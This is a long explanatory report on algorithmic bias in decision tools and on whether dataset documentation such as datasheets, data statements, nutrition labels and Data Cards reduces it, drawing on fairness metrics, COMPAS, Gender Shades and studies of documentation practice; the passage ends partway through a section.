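# Dataset documentation and algorithmic bias: what labels on training data can and cannot fix

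## How decision tools work and what bias in them means

Decision tools are software that scores or sorts people to inform a decision about them. Banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether someone under arrest will attend their hearing, and welfare offices to select applications for checking. Developers build most of these tools from training data, the records of past cases, and when a tool treats one group worse than another, people tend to suspect those records first. One response is to describe the data more carefully, in datasheets and dataset labels that explain where a dataset came from and which uses it is suitable for. Critics answer that unfairness also comes from a tool's design, the people who act on its output and the institution that uses it.

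### From past cases to new data

The example here is an invented city that pays a housing benefit and wants to know which applications contain errors worth investigating. The tool it uses resembles a real one in the Netherlands, described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Until now, caseworkers have chosen by hand which applications to investigate. Each investigation left a file with the applicant's income, rent, household and work history, and the investigator's conclusion. These files become the training data. They cover only applicants whom caseworkers investigated, so nobody knows how many errors the other applications contained. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in courts and banks. A court can observe re-arrest before trial only among people whom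 a judge released, and a bank can observe repayment only among people to whom it lent.

The developers then choose a target, the quantity that the model will learn to predict. The city cares about money paid out wrongly, and perhaps about fraud, but its files record whether an investigator wrote "error found". If that is the target, a slip on a form counts the same as a forged payslip. If the target is the sum overpaid, large families may rank higher because their benefits are larger. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, work through a similar choice at a university that wants to predict "student success". The university could measure success by grades, but if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a tool that predicts first-year grades may count against them where one that predicts second-year grades would not.

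In the next step, training, software searches the files for patterns that connect an applicant's details with the target. The result is a model, a rule that takes the details of a new application and returns a score. Here the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that an investigator would find an error. Developers also decide which details to feed in, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this choice can change which of two people scores higher.

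The city has to set a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case for action. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more people who made none. The city can't determine the right threshold from the files, because it depends on how the city weighs a missed error against a needless investigation and on how many investigators it employs.

A caseworker now sees the flag and may open an investigation or override the tool by deciding against its recommendation. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that investigators could demand applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The investigator's conclusion goes into a new file, and the next version of the model trains on it. By then, the tool's flags have helped determine which applications were investigated.

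### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which makes an estimate consistently too high or too low. If caseworkers in one district recorded every minor issue as an error and those elsewhere did not, the city's files would overstate the errors in that district, and so would the model's scores. In ordinary speech, bias means an unfair difference in how people fare. The two kinds of bias often occur together, but either can occur alone.

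Suppose the city prints its application form in only one language. Residents who read that language poorly make more mistakes, the investigators record those mistakes correctly, and the model predicts them well. Nothing in this process is statistically biased, but the city still investigates immigrants because they misread a form it could have translated. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect count of crimes would reflect objectionable social arrangements, including how a society defines crime, so data can be accurate and still unfit as a basis for policy. Conversely, a model that scores everybody slightly too high is statistically biased and wastes investigators' time, but it doesn't necessarily wrong one group more than another.

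*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a real case that involved hardly any technology. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order for the 2020/21 school year. Hiring ran late, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers yet, and pupils whose surnames began with Z waited two extra weeks. Most of them were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson observes that the list of names was already correct, so fixing the problem through the dataset would have meant changing people's surnames.

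Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from a statistical, moral or social norm, which covers both meanings. Bias therefore doesn't depend on code alone, and the same student-support software could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also covers sources of bias from the framing of the problem to deployment, and lists the idea that data is the sole cause among the field's "perpetual myths".

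From here on, this report uses "algorithmic bias" in the moral sense, to mean systematic and unfair differences between groups in the outcomes that a tool helps to produce. This definition doesn't specify a cause, and bad data may explain anywhere from all to none of the bias in a given case.

### Four measures from one table of counts

A difference has to be measured before it can be called unfair, and the problems begin with that measurement. Suppose the tool processes 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and the city somehow learns the truth about every application, flagged or not.

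| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, no error | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with an error | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no error | 860 | 720 |
| **Flag rate** | 10% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 4.4% | 10% |
| **False positive share** | 4% | 8% |
| **False discovery rate** | 40% | 40% |

The flag rate is the share of the whole group that the tool flags. The other three measures all start from the same wrongly flagged people, 40 in group A and 80 in group B, and divide by different things:

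- The false positive rate divides by everyone in the group whose application was in order (40 out of 900 in group A).
- The false positive share divides by everyone in the group (40 out of 1,000).
- The false discovery rate divides by everyone whom the tool flagged (40 out of 100).

On the last measure, the tool treats both groups equally. A caseworker who opens a flagged file has a 60% chance of finding an error, whichever group the applicant belongs to. But among the same 2,000 applications, a member of group B who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a member of group A who did the same. Mitchell and colleagues connect the disagreement between the two measures with a difference in viewpoint. The decision-maker knows only who was flagged, and the false discovery rate is calculated among those applicants. The people under scrutiny would probably see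 the tool in a way closer to the false positive rate, which is calculated among everyone who filled in the form correctly.

The names of these error rates are often confused. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) sets out the usual convention, in which the false positive rate is a fraction of the people with the same actual outcome and the false discovery rate is a fraction of the people with the same prediction. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. In any published audit, it is safer to check the denominator than to rely on the name.

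A better tool could not make all the measures equal while the groups' true rates differ. In the table, 10% of group A's applications contain an error, compared with 20% of group B's. If flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool catches the same proportion of errors in each, it must flag more people in group B, and more of them wrongly. Group B also has fewer people who made no error, so its false positive rate must be higher.

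Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the link as an equation. Write p for the true rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of real errors that the tool misses (40% in both groups here). Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 4.4%. For group B it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 10%. The second and third factors are the same for both groups, so the entire gap comes from p.

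The city can shift the inequality from one measure to another. Suppose it raises the threshold for group B, so that wrongful flags there fall from 80 to 40 and correct flags fall from 120 to 90. This equalises the false positive share, but the false discovery rate is now 31% in group B and 40% in group A, so a flagged member of group A is more likely to be innocent than a flagged member of group B. The tool also misses 55% of the errors in group B but only 40% of those in group A. The false positive rates still differ slightly, at 5% in group B and 4.4% in group A.

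Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores instead of flags. They set three conditions. A given score must mean the same probability in both groups, people who have the predicted trait must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the true rates are equal. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to human judgement. The city's caseworkers faced the same conflict when they picked files by hand, although they never tabulated the results.

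The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Chouldechova used the same records, from Broward County, Florida, and found recorded reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates were so far apart, ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right on the measures they used.

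These rates may be unreliable, though. Mitchell and colleagues note that such data usually measure crime by re-arrest, so a group that the police watch more closely will look more criminal than it is. The benefit tool has the same weakness, because in practice the city never learns the truth about every application, and "contains an error" means that an investigator said so. A fairness measure can therefore reproduce a fault in the data and hide it. Small groups are a further problem, which Ferrara (2026) discusses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. With 100 applicants in each group instead of 1,000, the false positive rates above would be based on 4 people and 8 people, and chance alone could plausibly produce the gap.

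### The tool and the system around it

Suppose a flag led to a phone call offering help with the form instead of an investigation. Every number in the table would stay the same, but few people would mind being flagged wrongly. The complaints would come from people whose errors the tool missed and who therefore got no call. Chouldechova mentions a real tool roughly like this, which American federal courts use to direct support to people under supervision after a conviction. The counts alone therefore cannot establish whether a tool's outcomes are fair, because they leave out what a flag does to a person.

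Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that attributing it to a tool inside one is a mistake. In their field, a socio-technical system combines technical and social components. For a decision tool, that means the tool together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions that turn its output into outcomes, or "the whole system" for short. At a bail hearing, the tool produces a risk score and the whole system produces a decision to release, set bail or detain. Judges make that decision, and Selbst and colleagues cite evidence that they do not follow the scores consistently.

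Caseworkers' decisions can widen the disparity between groups even if the model doesn't change. The tool wrongly flagged 40 people in group A and 80 in group B, a ratio of one to two. If caseworkers investigate every flagged application from group B but drop half of those from group A, regardless of whether they contain errors, the city wrongly investigates 20 people in group A and 80 in group B, a ratio of one to four.

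*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) goes further and proposes that the working of the overall system cannot be derived from its components at all. This is a starting assumption, not a finding. In the example just given, the derivation is easy once one knows what the caseworkers do, but in practice hardly anyone knows this. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional frames, and observes that a data scientist and a caseworker in the same employment service see different parts of the system and form different pictures of the whole.

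In the invented city, the data stage includes the old case files and the habits of the caseworkers who decided whom to investigate. The design stage includes the choice of target, the training, the resulting score and the threshold. Deployment is the use of the tool on real cases, including the caseworker's decision and what then happens to the applicant. Deployment also produces new case files, which later become data. The stages overlap. The developers choose the target, but investigators wrote its values into the files years earlier, and a manager can move the threshold long after the developers have left.

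## What dataset documentation records and how it is meant to reduce bias

Dataset documentation is any structured description of where a dataset came from, what it contains, what its limits are and which uses suit it. It supplies facts that the data alone doesn't show. The invented city's case files, for example, have columns for income, rent and "error found", but nothing in those columns shows that caseworkers picked which applications to investigate, or that one district may have recorded small mistakes that the others ignored. Researchers have proposed several standard forms of documentation since 2018.

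### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in March 2018, proposes that the creators of every dataset write answers to a standard list of questions. The proposal is modeled on electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, however simple, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions fall into seven groups. The table gives one shortened question from each group, with an answer that the city might write for its case files.

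| Group | Sample question | Possible answer for the case files |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset? | To keep a record of investigations, not to train software |
| Composition | Is it a sample, and does it represent the larger set? | It holds only applications that caseworkers chose to investigate |
| Collection process | Did the people in it consent? | Not to this use |
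| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did anyone do to the raw data? | Clerks reduced each investigator's report to "error found" or "no error" |
| Uses | Are there tasks to avoid? | Estimating how common errors are among all applicants |
| Distribution | Will outsiders receive it? | No, because it contains financial details |
| Maintenance | Who will correct mistakes in it? | The benefits office |

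Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They don't want software to fill in the answers, because writing them is supposed to make creators think. They revised the questions for about a year, partly by trying them out with product teams at two American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in an early version, so such questions are now mixed in with the others.

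Gebru and colleagues wrote an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007 for face recognition research. They report that 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are White, and they advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. A developer could learn a lot from the datasheet, but its percentages come from a study published seven years after the dataset, and it gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet doesn't verify what a dataset contains.

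### Data statements

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a form of documentation for collections of speech and writing. People of different ages, regions and classes use language differently, so software trained on one population's language may fail on another's. Yet Bender and Friedman cite two surveys of conference papers in which between 33% and 81% of the papers did not even name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

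A full data statement explains why the curators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, who the speakers were, and in what situation they spoke or wrote. It also describes the annotators, who attached categories to the texts. Bender and Friedman's example is a set of about 19,000 tweets that annotators sorted by whether they contained hate speech. The researchers recruited 16 of the annotators for their understanding of feminism, and these 16 had experience as activists. The other 1,065 were online workers, and the statement can give little more about them than their country of residence. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television programme. Someone building a filter for a British football forum could see from this that the examples came from arguments rather different from those on the forum.

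Papers that reuse a dataset would carry a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the full statement.

### The Dataset Nutrition Label and its redesign

The demonstration datasheet for the face photographs fills six pages. A dataset label is a much shorter summary, designed for someone still deciding whether to use the data. Holland, Hosny and colleagues launched the first one in 2018 and describe it in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*. They modelled it on the nutrition facts panel that American law requires on food. In their survey of people who work with data, 47% said they did some analysis of a dataset before building a model, but 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for such analysis.

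The prototype had seven modules, some textual and some statistical, which a label maker could combine as needed. It handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. It was meant partly to reveal proxies, which are details that indicate a person's group even when the group isn't recorded. For example, a first name often indicates gender.

The label's makers then asked data scientists, product managers and dataset owners what they thought. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single static label could not be relevant to everyone, because people build so many different tools from the same data. Many practitioners also wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time or expertise to find the relevant information. They usually came to a dataset with a task in mind, so they wanted to know about the problems relevant to that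 task.

The city's files are a reasonable basis for studying how long investigations take but a poor one for estimating how many applicants make errors, so a single overall grade for the dataset would mislead some users.

In the second version of the label, which the team previewed in 2020, the user therefore chooses an intended use and then a prediction method, and the label shows alerts for that combination. An alert's colour indicates whether the problem has a known mitigation, and green marks information that needs no action. A separate pane gives a general description of the dataset, with many questions borrowed from datasheets. Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, an account by one of the makers, compares the alerts to allergen warnings on food. Its example is a dataset on evictions in New York, in which some counts of rent-stabilised homes are estimates. The label includes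 this information and explains how to find and remove the estimates.

Consumer Reports later announced a third version of the label for early 2023, along with a tool for making labels. The Data Nutrition Project, which created all three versions, again designed the label for data scientists who have a particular purpose in mind. According to the newsletter article *Data Tools*, this version covers the data's intended and known uses, cleaning, ethical or technical reviews, subpopulations and possible risks.

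### Data Cards

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe another format, which they developed at Google, where they made 22 cards with 12 teams. Their template covers 31 themes at three levels of detail, because its intended readers range from engineers to lawyers. On sensitive personal attributes, for example, the first question is whether the dataset contains any, the next is whether the creators collected each one deliberately, and the last are why they included it and how this might affect the dataset's use. Teams found the last kind hardest to answer because they had to explain things they had never written down.

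Two teams made changes as a result of their cards. One had marked the apparent age of people in photographs, and reviewers of its card noticed that almost 40% of the ages were "unknown". The team attributed this to how small the people appeared, many of them taking up less than 1% of the photograph, and added an explanation to the card. Another team was assembling biographies from around the world to test translation software. Writing the card took about 20 hours and led the team to reconsider how it had selected the biographies, which delayed the project but, in Pushkarna and colleagues' view, produced a more carefully designed dataset. Both examples are encouraging, but they were reported by the people who invented the format and helped with the cards.

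### From a document to a fairer outcome

All these proposals rely on roughly the same steps. The creator reflects on the data, the document states a limit, a developer notices it and acts on it, the tool changes, and people get fairer outcomes. Some of these steps are explicit in the proposals, and others are implicit.

The first link depends on creators answering the questions thoughtfully and early enough to change their plans. In the best case, they fix the dataset before releasing it, so developers don't have to notice its problems. That isn't possible for the city because its caseworkers wrote their files over many years without knowing they were creating training data.

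The document can state a limit only if its writer knows about it and is willing to write it down. A clerk in the benefits office may not know that one district records errors more strictly than the rest. Gebru and colleagues add that dataset creators often lack the demographic details needed to look for bias, and that a frank datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk.

The developer must then receive the document, read it and see why the limit matters for this tool. The redesigned nutrition label mainly addresses this step. To act on the warning, the developer also needs time, authority and an alternative, such as better data or permission to abandon the project. If the city has no other files and a launch date in three months, the developer may go ahead despite fully understanding the problem.

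Next, the repair has to change how the tool behaves. If the developer corrects the strict district's records but the model's errors have another cause, the scores will hardly improve. Even a better model helps applicants only if its scores lead caseworkers to make better decisions. In the earlier example, the caseworkers' choices alone doubled the disparity.

If each of the six steps succeeded four times out of five, independently of the others, all six would succeed about one time in four. The real probabilities are unknown, and a dataset creator who fixes the data directly can skip several steps, but even good documentation can do little to reduce bias if a later step fails.

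Bender and Friedman illustrate the chain with an invented case. An American university hospital builds a system that detects outbreaks of disease from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system performs badly there and leads physicians to order unnecessary tests. The developers eventually find that a component made by another organisation had been trained to recognise English from carefully edited British and American texts, and was discarding most tweets from Abuja as "not English". Bender and Friedman argue that with a data statement for every component, the hospital's IT staff could have spotted the mismatch and asked for a replacement before the system went live. This is plausible, but it requires the staff to read the documentation of a component they didn't choose and may not know is there.

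### A face dataset with few darker-skinned women

Documentation seems most likely to reduce bias when the fault is something that dataset creators can count. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces in photographs as male or female. They first found that darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A and 7.4% in Adience, two existing datasets for testing face-analysis software. For a more balanced test, they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set.

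The three products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it a false discovery rate. Its figures fit together only if they are shares of the people in each group.)

A company could have missed this by testing on people in the same proportions as in IJB-A, where darker-skinned women are a small group. A product that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and nobody else would be 98.5% accurate on that test, but 92.6% accurate on the parliamentarians.

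Suppose that the training data has a similar shortage and comes with a datasheet. One of the composition questions is which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how large they are, so the creators count and write down 4.4%. A developer who plans to sell the software worldwide sees the figure and understands it without special expertise. The remedy, also fairly clear, is to collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, retrain the model and test it separately on each group. Each step up to the change in the tool is therefore likely to happen.

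The historical case is less certain because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that poorer photographs could not fully explain the errors, since the pattern also appeared among the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality. But they allowed that the cause might be facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, rather than skin colour itself. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a follow-up study in which skin type had only a minimal effect. More photographs of darker-skinned women might help in either case, since they would also add some of the missing shapes and styles, but a datasheet that counted only skin types would not have identified the cause.

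The problem persisted after 2018. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft, along with an openly available one, on a different dataset. Accuracy was again lowest for African-American women.

Whether a more accurate classifier would help these women depends on how it is used. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that American police were more likely to run face recognition searches on African-Americans than on other people, and more accurate software would not change whom officers choose to search.

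### What the makers concede

None of the researchers who developed dataset documentation presents it as a cure for bias. Gebru and colleagues write that it is not a complete solution, partly because creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Bender and Friedman call data statements infrastructure and compare them to accessible technology in a workplace. Disabled people need that technology to work there, but they also need an employer who will hire them.

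Chmielinski and colleagues go furthest, holding that automated decision systems "will always exhibit some form of bias" because every decision in their development, from the original business purpose to the training of the model, pushes them towards some intended outcome. Their aim is therefore to manage bias and reduce harm. By tracing bias partly to the business purpose, which isn't a property of a dataset, they concede part of the critics' case.

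They also warn that someone could use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset, making it look respectable despite known faults. They thought this was impossible with the 2020 version but possible with later ones. At the time, the project's team needed access to a dataset to make its label, and it was considering automated ways to produce labels for private data. The risk presumably grows when a dataset's owner can produce the label without an outside check.

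Documentation can also fail without any intent to deceive. Bender and Friedman imagine a future where a research association makes data statements compulsory, and some researchers stop creating datasets because it is easier to reuse old ones and copy their statements. Pushkarna and colleagues observed a milder form of copying at Google. Teams started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, and carried over answers that were wrong for the new data. When teams were unsure of an answer, they tended to write "N/A".

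### Measuring bias for the documentation

Most of these documents describe problems in words, and readers may disagree about how serious a problem is. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "data bias profile" of three numbers.

The simplest measure of imbalance between groups is the larger or historically advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share. In a collection of skin photographs where 86% show lighter skin and 14% show the darkest types, the imbalance is 0.72.

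Another number measures how well the rest of the data serves as a proxy for a person's group, such as sex or race. The researchers train a second model to guess the group from that data, and record how often it rates a random member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a random member of the other. A result of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. Chest X-rays scored 0.998 for the patient's sex, and a set of American court records scored 0.69 for race.

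The third number is meant to detect biased targets, which are past outcomes recorded wrongly to one group's disadvantage. The paper calls this "label bias". The number is the average of two differences, both based on how often a model ranks a truly positive case above a truly negative one. The first is the difference between this rate within the advantaged group and within the disadvantaged group. The second is the difference between how often the model ranks advantaged positives above disadvantaged negatives and how often it ranks disadvantaged positives above advantaged negatives. The average should rise when the disadvantaged group's targets are corrupted, because its cases become harder to tell apart.

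Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged seven datasets to find out which faults matter most. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive targets to negative, which is like recording good borrowers as bad ones. They then tested the models on undamaged data. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share of actual positives that the model found.

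| Task and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, African-Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime rates, non-white people | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
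| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumours, people with the darkest skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight tests, whereas changing all its positive targets did so in six. Biased targets did the most damage where proxies were strong, because the model could then infer group membership and learn to score the group's members lower.

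This complicates the lesson of *Gender Shades*. A missing group is the easiest fault to document, but in these tests it usually mattered less than wrong targets, which a dataset's creator may not know about. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the tasks differ and nobody outside the companies knew what their training data contained. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their result to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend using scarce data on disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, because without test data on these groups, nobody would discover a gap.

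They also claim, more boldly, that when 20% of a group's positive targets are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. I'd treat this claim with more caution.

The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight tests, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for unmarried people.

The "undamaged" data consists of random samples from the original datasets, which may already contain biased targets. The reoffending records, for instance, come from the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of the bias that the researchers added.

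The profile is a prototype with no thresholds to separate mild from serious bias. On the reoffending data, the measure of biased targets barely changed even when the researchers corrupted the targets heavily. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that numbers alone may not distinguish corrupted data from accurate data about groups that really differ. If the city's files produced a high score, the cause could be a district that recorded immigrants' errors too strictly, or a form that immigrants found harder to fill in. Someone would have to talk to the caseworkers and look at the form to find out which.

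## Whether documentation and labels change what people do

Researchers have studied whether people document a dataset's problems, whether developers notice those problems and whether they act on them. The evidence is better on the first two questions than on the third.

### Noticing problems in a dataset

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran an experiment on whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. All 23 participants worked with training data or models, and eight were students. Each received an assignment from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted software to find faces in its security footage and then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces, supposedly a random sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white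 people.

Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. Everyone worked on a plan for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

Ten of the 11 participants who had a datasheet opened it without encouragement, although three complained about its length and put it aside for a while. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet.

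The difference is encouraging, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. An experiment would need about 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

The result gets some extra support from what participants were looking at when they raised their first issue. In the datasheet group, four were reading the datasheet and three were looking at the assignment or the photographs. In the other group, all four who raised an issue were looking at the assignment or the photographs. The assignment and photographs, which both groups had, therefore prompted about the same share of each group, and the datasheet accounts for the rest of the difference, although some of the four who were reading it might have noticed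 a problem later anyway.

Boyd also reports that the datasheet group noticed issues earlier, but "earlier" only means that more of them spoke up during the task rather than in the interview. Boyd did not trust the timings enough to compare them in minutes, because it was often unclear when someone had noticed a problem. For example, some participants mentioned a troubling use of face recognition without objecting to it. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when more engineers than usual may have been thinking about race and policing.

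### Problems that the datasheet left out

Boyd had planted four problems in the assignment. The datasheet covered only the two that concerned the data: the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented, and the imbalance could make the software less accurate for some groups. The other two concerned the software's use, which could violate the privacy of people in the shops and lead to them being punished for crimes they had not committed.

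Across both groups, including the interviews, 15 participants mentioned discrimination caused by unrepresentative data and nine mentioned privacy or consent in the training data. Only five mentioned privacy in the shops and one mentioned punishment for predicted crimes, but seven raised the high stakes of face recognition, particularly when it identifies the wrong person.

It is unclear whether the datasheet made people more or less likely to notice problems of use, because Boyd's breakdown by group doesn't match these totals. For example, the breakdown has three mentions of predicted crimes, while the totals have one.

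The participants' comments give mixed evidence on whether datasheets help people notice issues. The person who noticed the most issues had no datasheet. They doubted that a face could reveal suspicious behaviour, and worried that data on repeat offenders would come from the police and reflect whom they tended to catch. Another participant had a datasheet and at first dismissed much of it as irrelevant, but became uneasy on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. This led the participant to wonder about the security cameras and to doubt the whole project.

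A third participant was somewhat reassured that the datasheet existed at all, taking it as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. This participant still read it critically and thought about the ethical issues for longer than anyone else, but a busier reader might have felt reassured and stopped there.

By the end of the interviews, all but one of the 23 participants had named at least one ethical issue. Boyd suggests that simply asking developers about such issues from time to time might help considerably. That would take less work than writing a datasheet, but it can only bring out what developers already know or can work out, which may not include how the data were selected.

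### What people write when they document data

The datasheet in the experiment stated two of the problems openly, but people documenting their own data may be less forthcoming. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with.

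The practitioners generally thought documentation was useful, for instance because it would help new colleagues understand the data. But the interviewers had to prompt them, some more than once, before they connected the questions with fairness or other ethical concerns. When asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five participants gave some version of "no", and others listed only uses that a policy or regulation already ruled out. They tended to think much more about whether they were allowed to use the data than about whether they should.

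Their working conditions help explain this. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. The same participant objected to speculating about harm, since people could abuse any data. Several others found it hard to imagine future uses. Participants also said colleagues often skimmed or ignored existing documentation and asked its author for a meeting instead.

Answering the questions is supposed to make dataset creators think, and some of the 14 participants said it had. One started to consider which questions applied to other datasets. Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants all the questions in one document, without the guidance on when to answer each one. The participants were also describing datasets that already existed, so it was too late to change their plans.

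Larger studies have counted what people write on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. The site provides a five-section template for documenting datasets, called a "dataset card". The section on considerations for using the data covers social impact, biases and other limitations.

The earliest of these counts, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). It found that 28% of the 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 had a card with any content. In a sample of 321 cards, about 9% had anything in the section on considerations, and only 12% identified the people who had annotated the data.

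*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reports that by March 2023 the site had more than three times as many datasets, but the share with a non-empty card had risen only to 31%. The 7,433 datasets with these cards accounted for 95% of all downloads, so most downloads came with some documentation. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had content in all five sections, compared with 8% of those that nobody had downloaded.

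Yet even in the top 100, the section on considerations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70%. Word counts are a crude measure, since one sentence warning against estimating error rates from the city's files could prevent a serious mistake. But a card can have something in every section and still contain very little about bias.

In a more recent count covering a narrower field, *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, counting research papers and websites as documentation. It used a generous standard, treating consent, for example, as covered if the documentation mentioned any one of nine related points. Even so, licensing and ownership was the only ethical topic covered for more than half of the datasets.

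What teams documented depended heavily on how they had collected their data. Teams that took recordings from the internet in bulk hardly ever mentioned consent or privacy. Teams that dealt with the speakers directly did better, and more than half wrote something about how well different groups were represented. Some of the datasets are older than the idea of a datasheet, so Hutiri and colleagues' count doesn't show whether newer documentation is better.

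Good documentation can be specific enough to guide a developer. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, looked for high-quality examples and selected ten datasheets and ten model cards (short documents on a trained model's intended use and performance). They found many statements that engineers could turn into requirements for a system, such as limits on its use. They also found repetition and uneven detail, even in this favourable sample.

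### What developers do with the information

Boyd's participants planned their next steps but didn't build anything. The four who considered looking for a different dataset all had the datasheet, and the one who considered abandoning the project did not. Chance could easily explain such small numbers, but they fit the worry that a document about data leads developers to look for solutions in the data.

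Participants who wanted to change the mix of faces disagreed about what the right mix would be:

| Proposed mix of faces | Participants in favour |
|---|---|
| The shops' customers or local population | 4 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 4 |
| The population of the United States | 2 |
| The criminal population | 1 |
| Whatever makes accuracy similar across groups | 2 |

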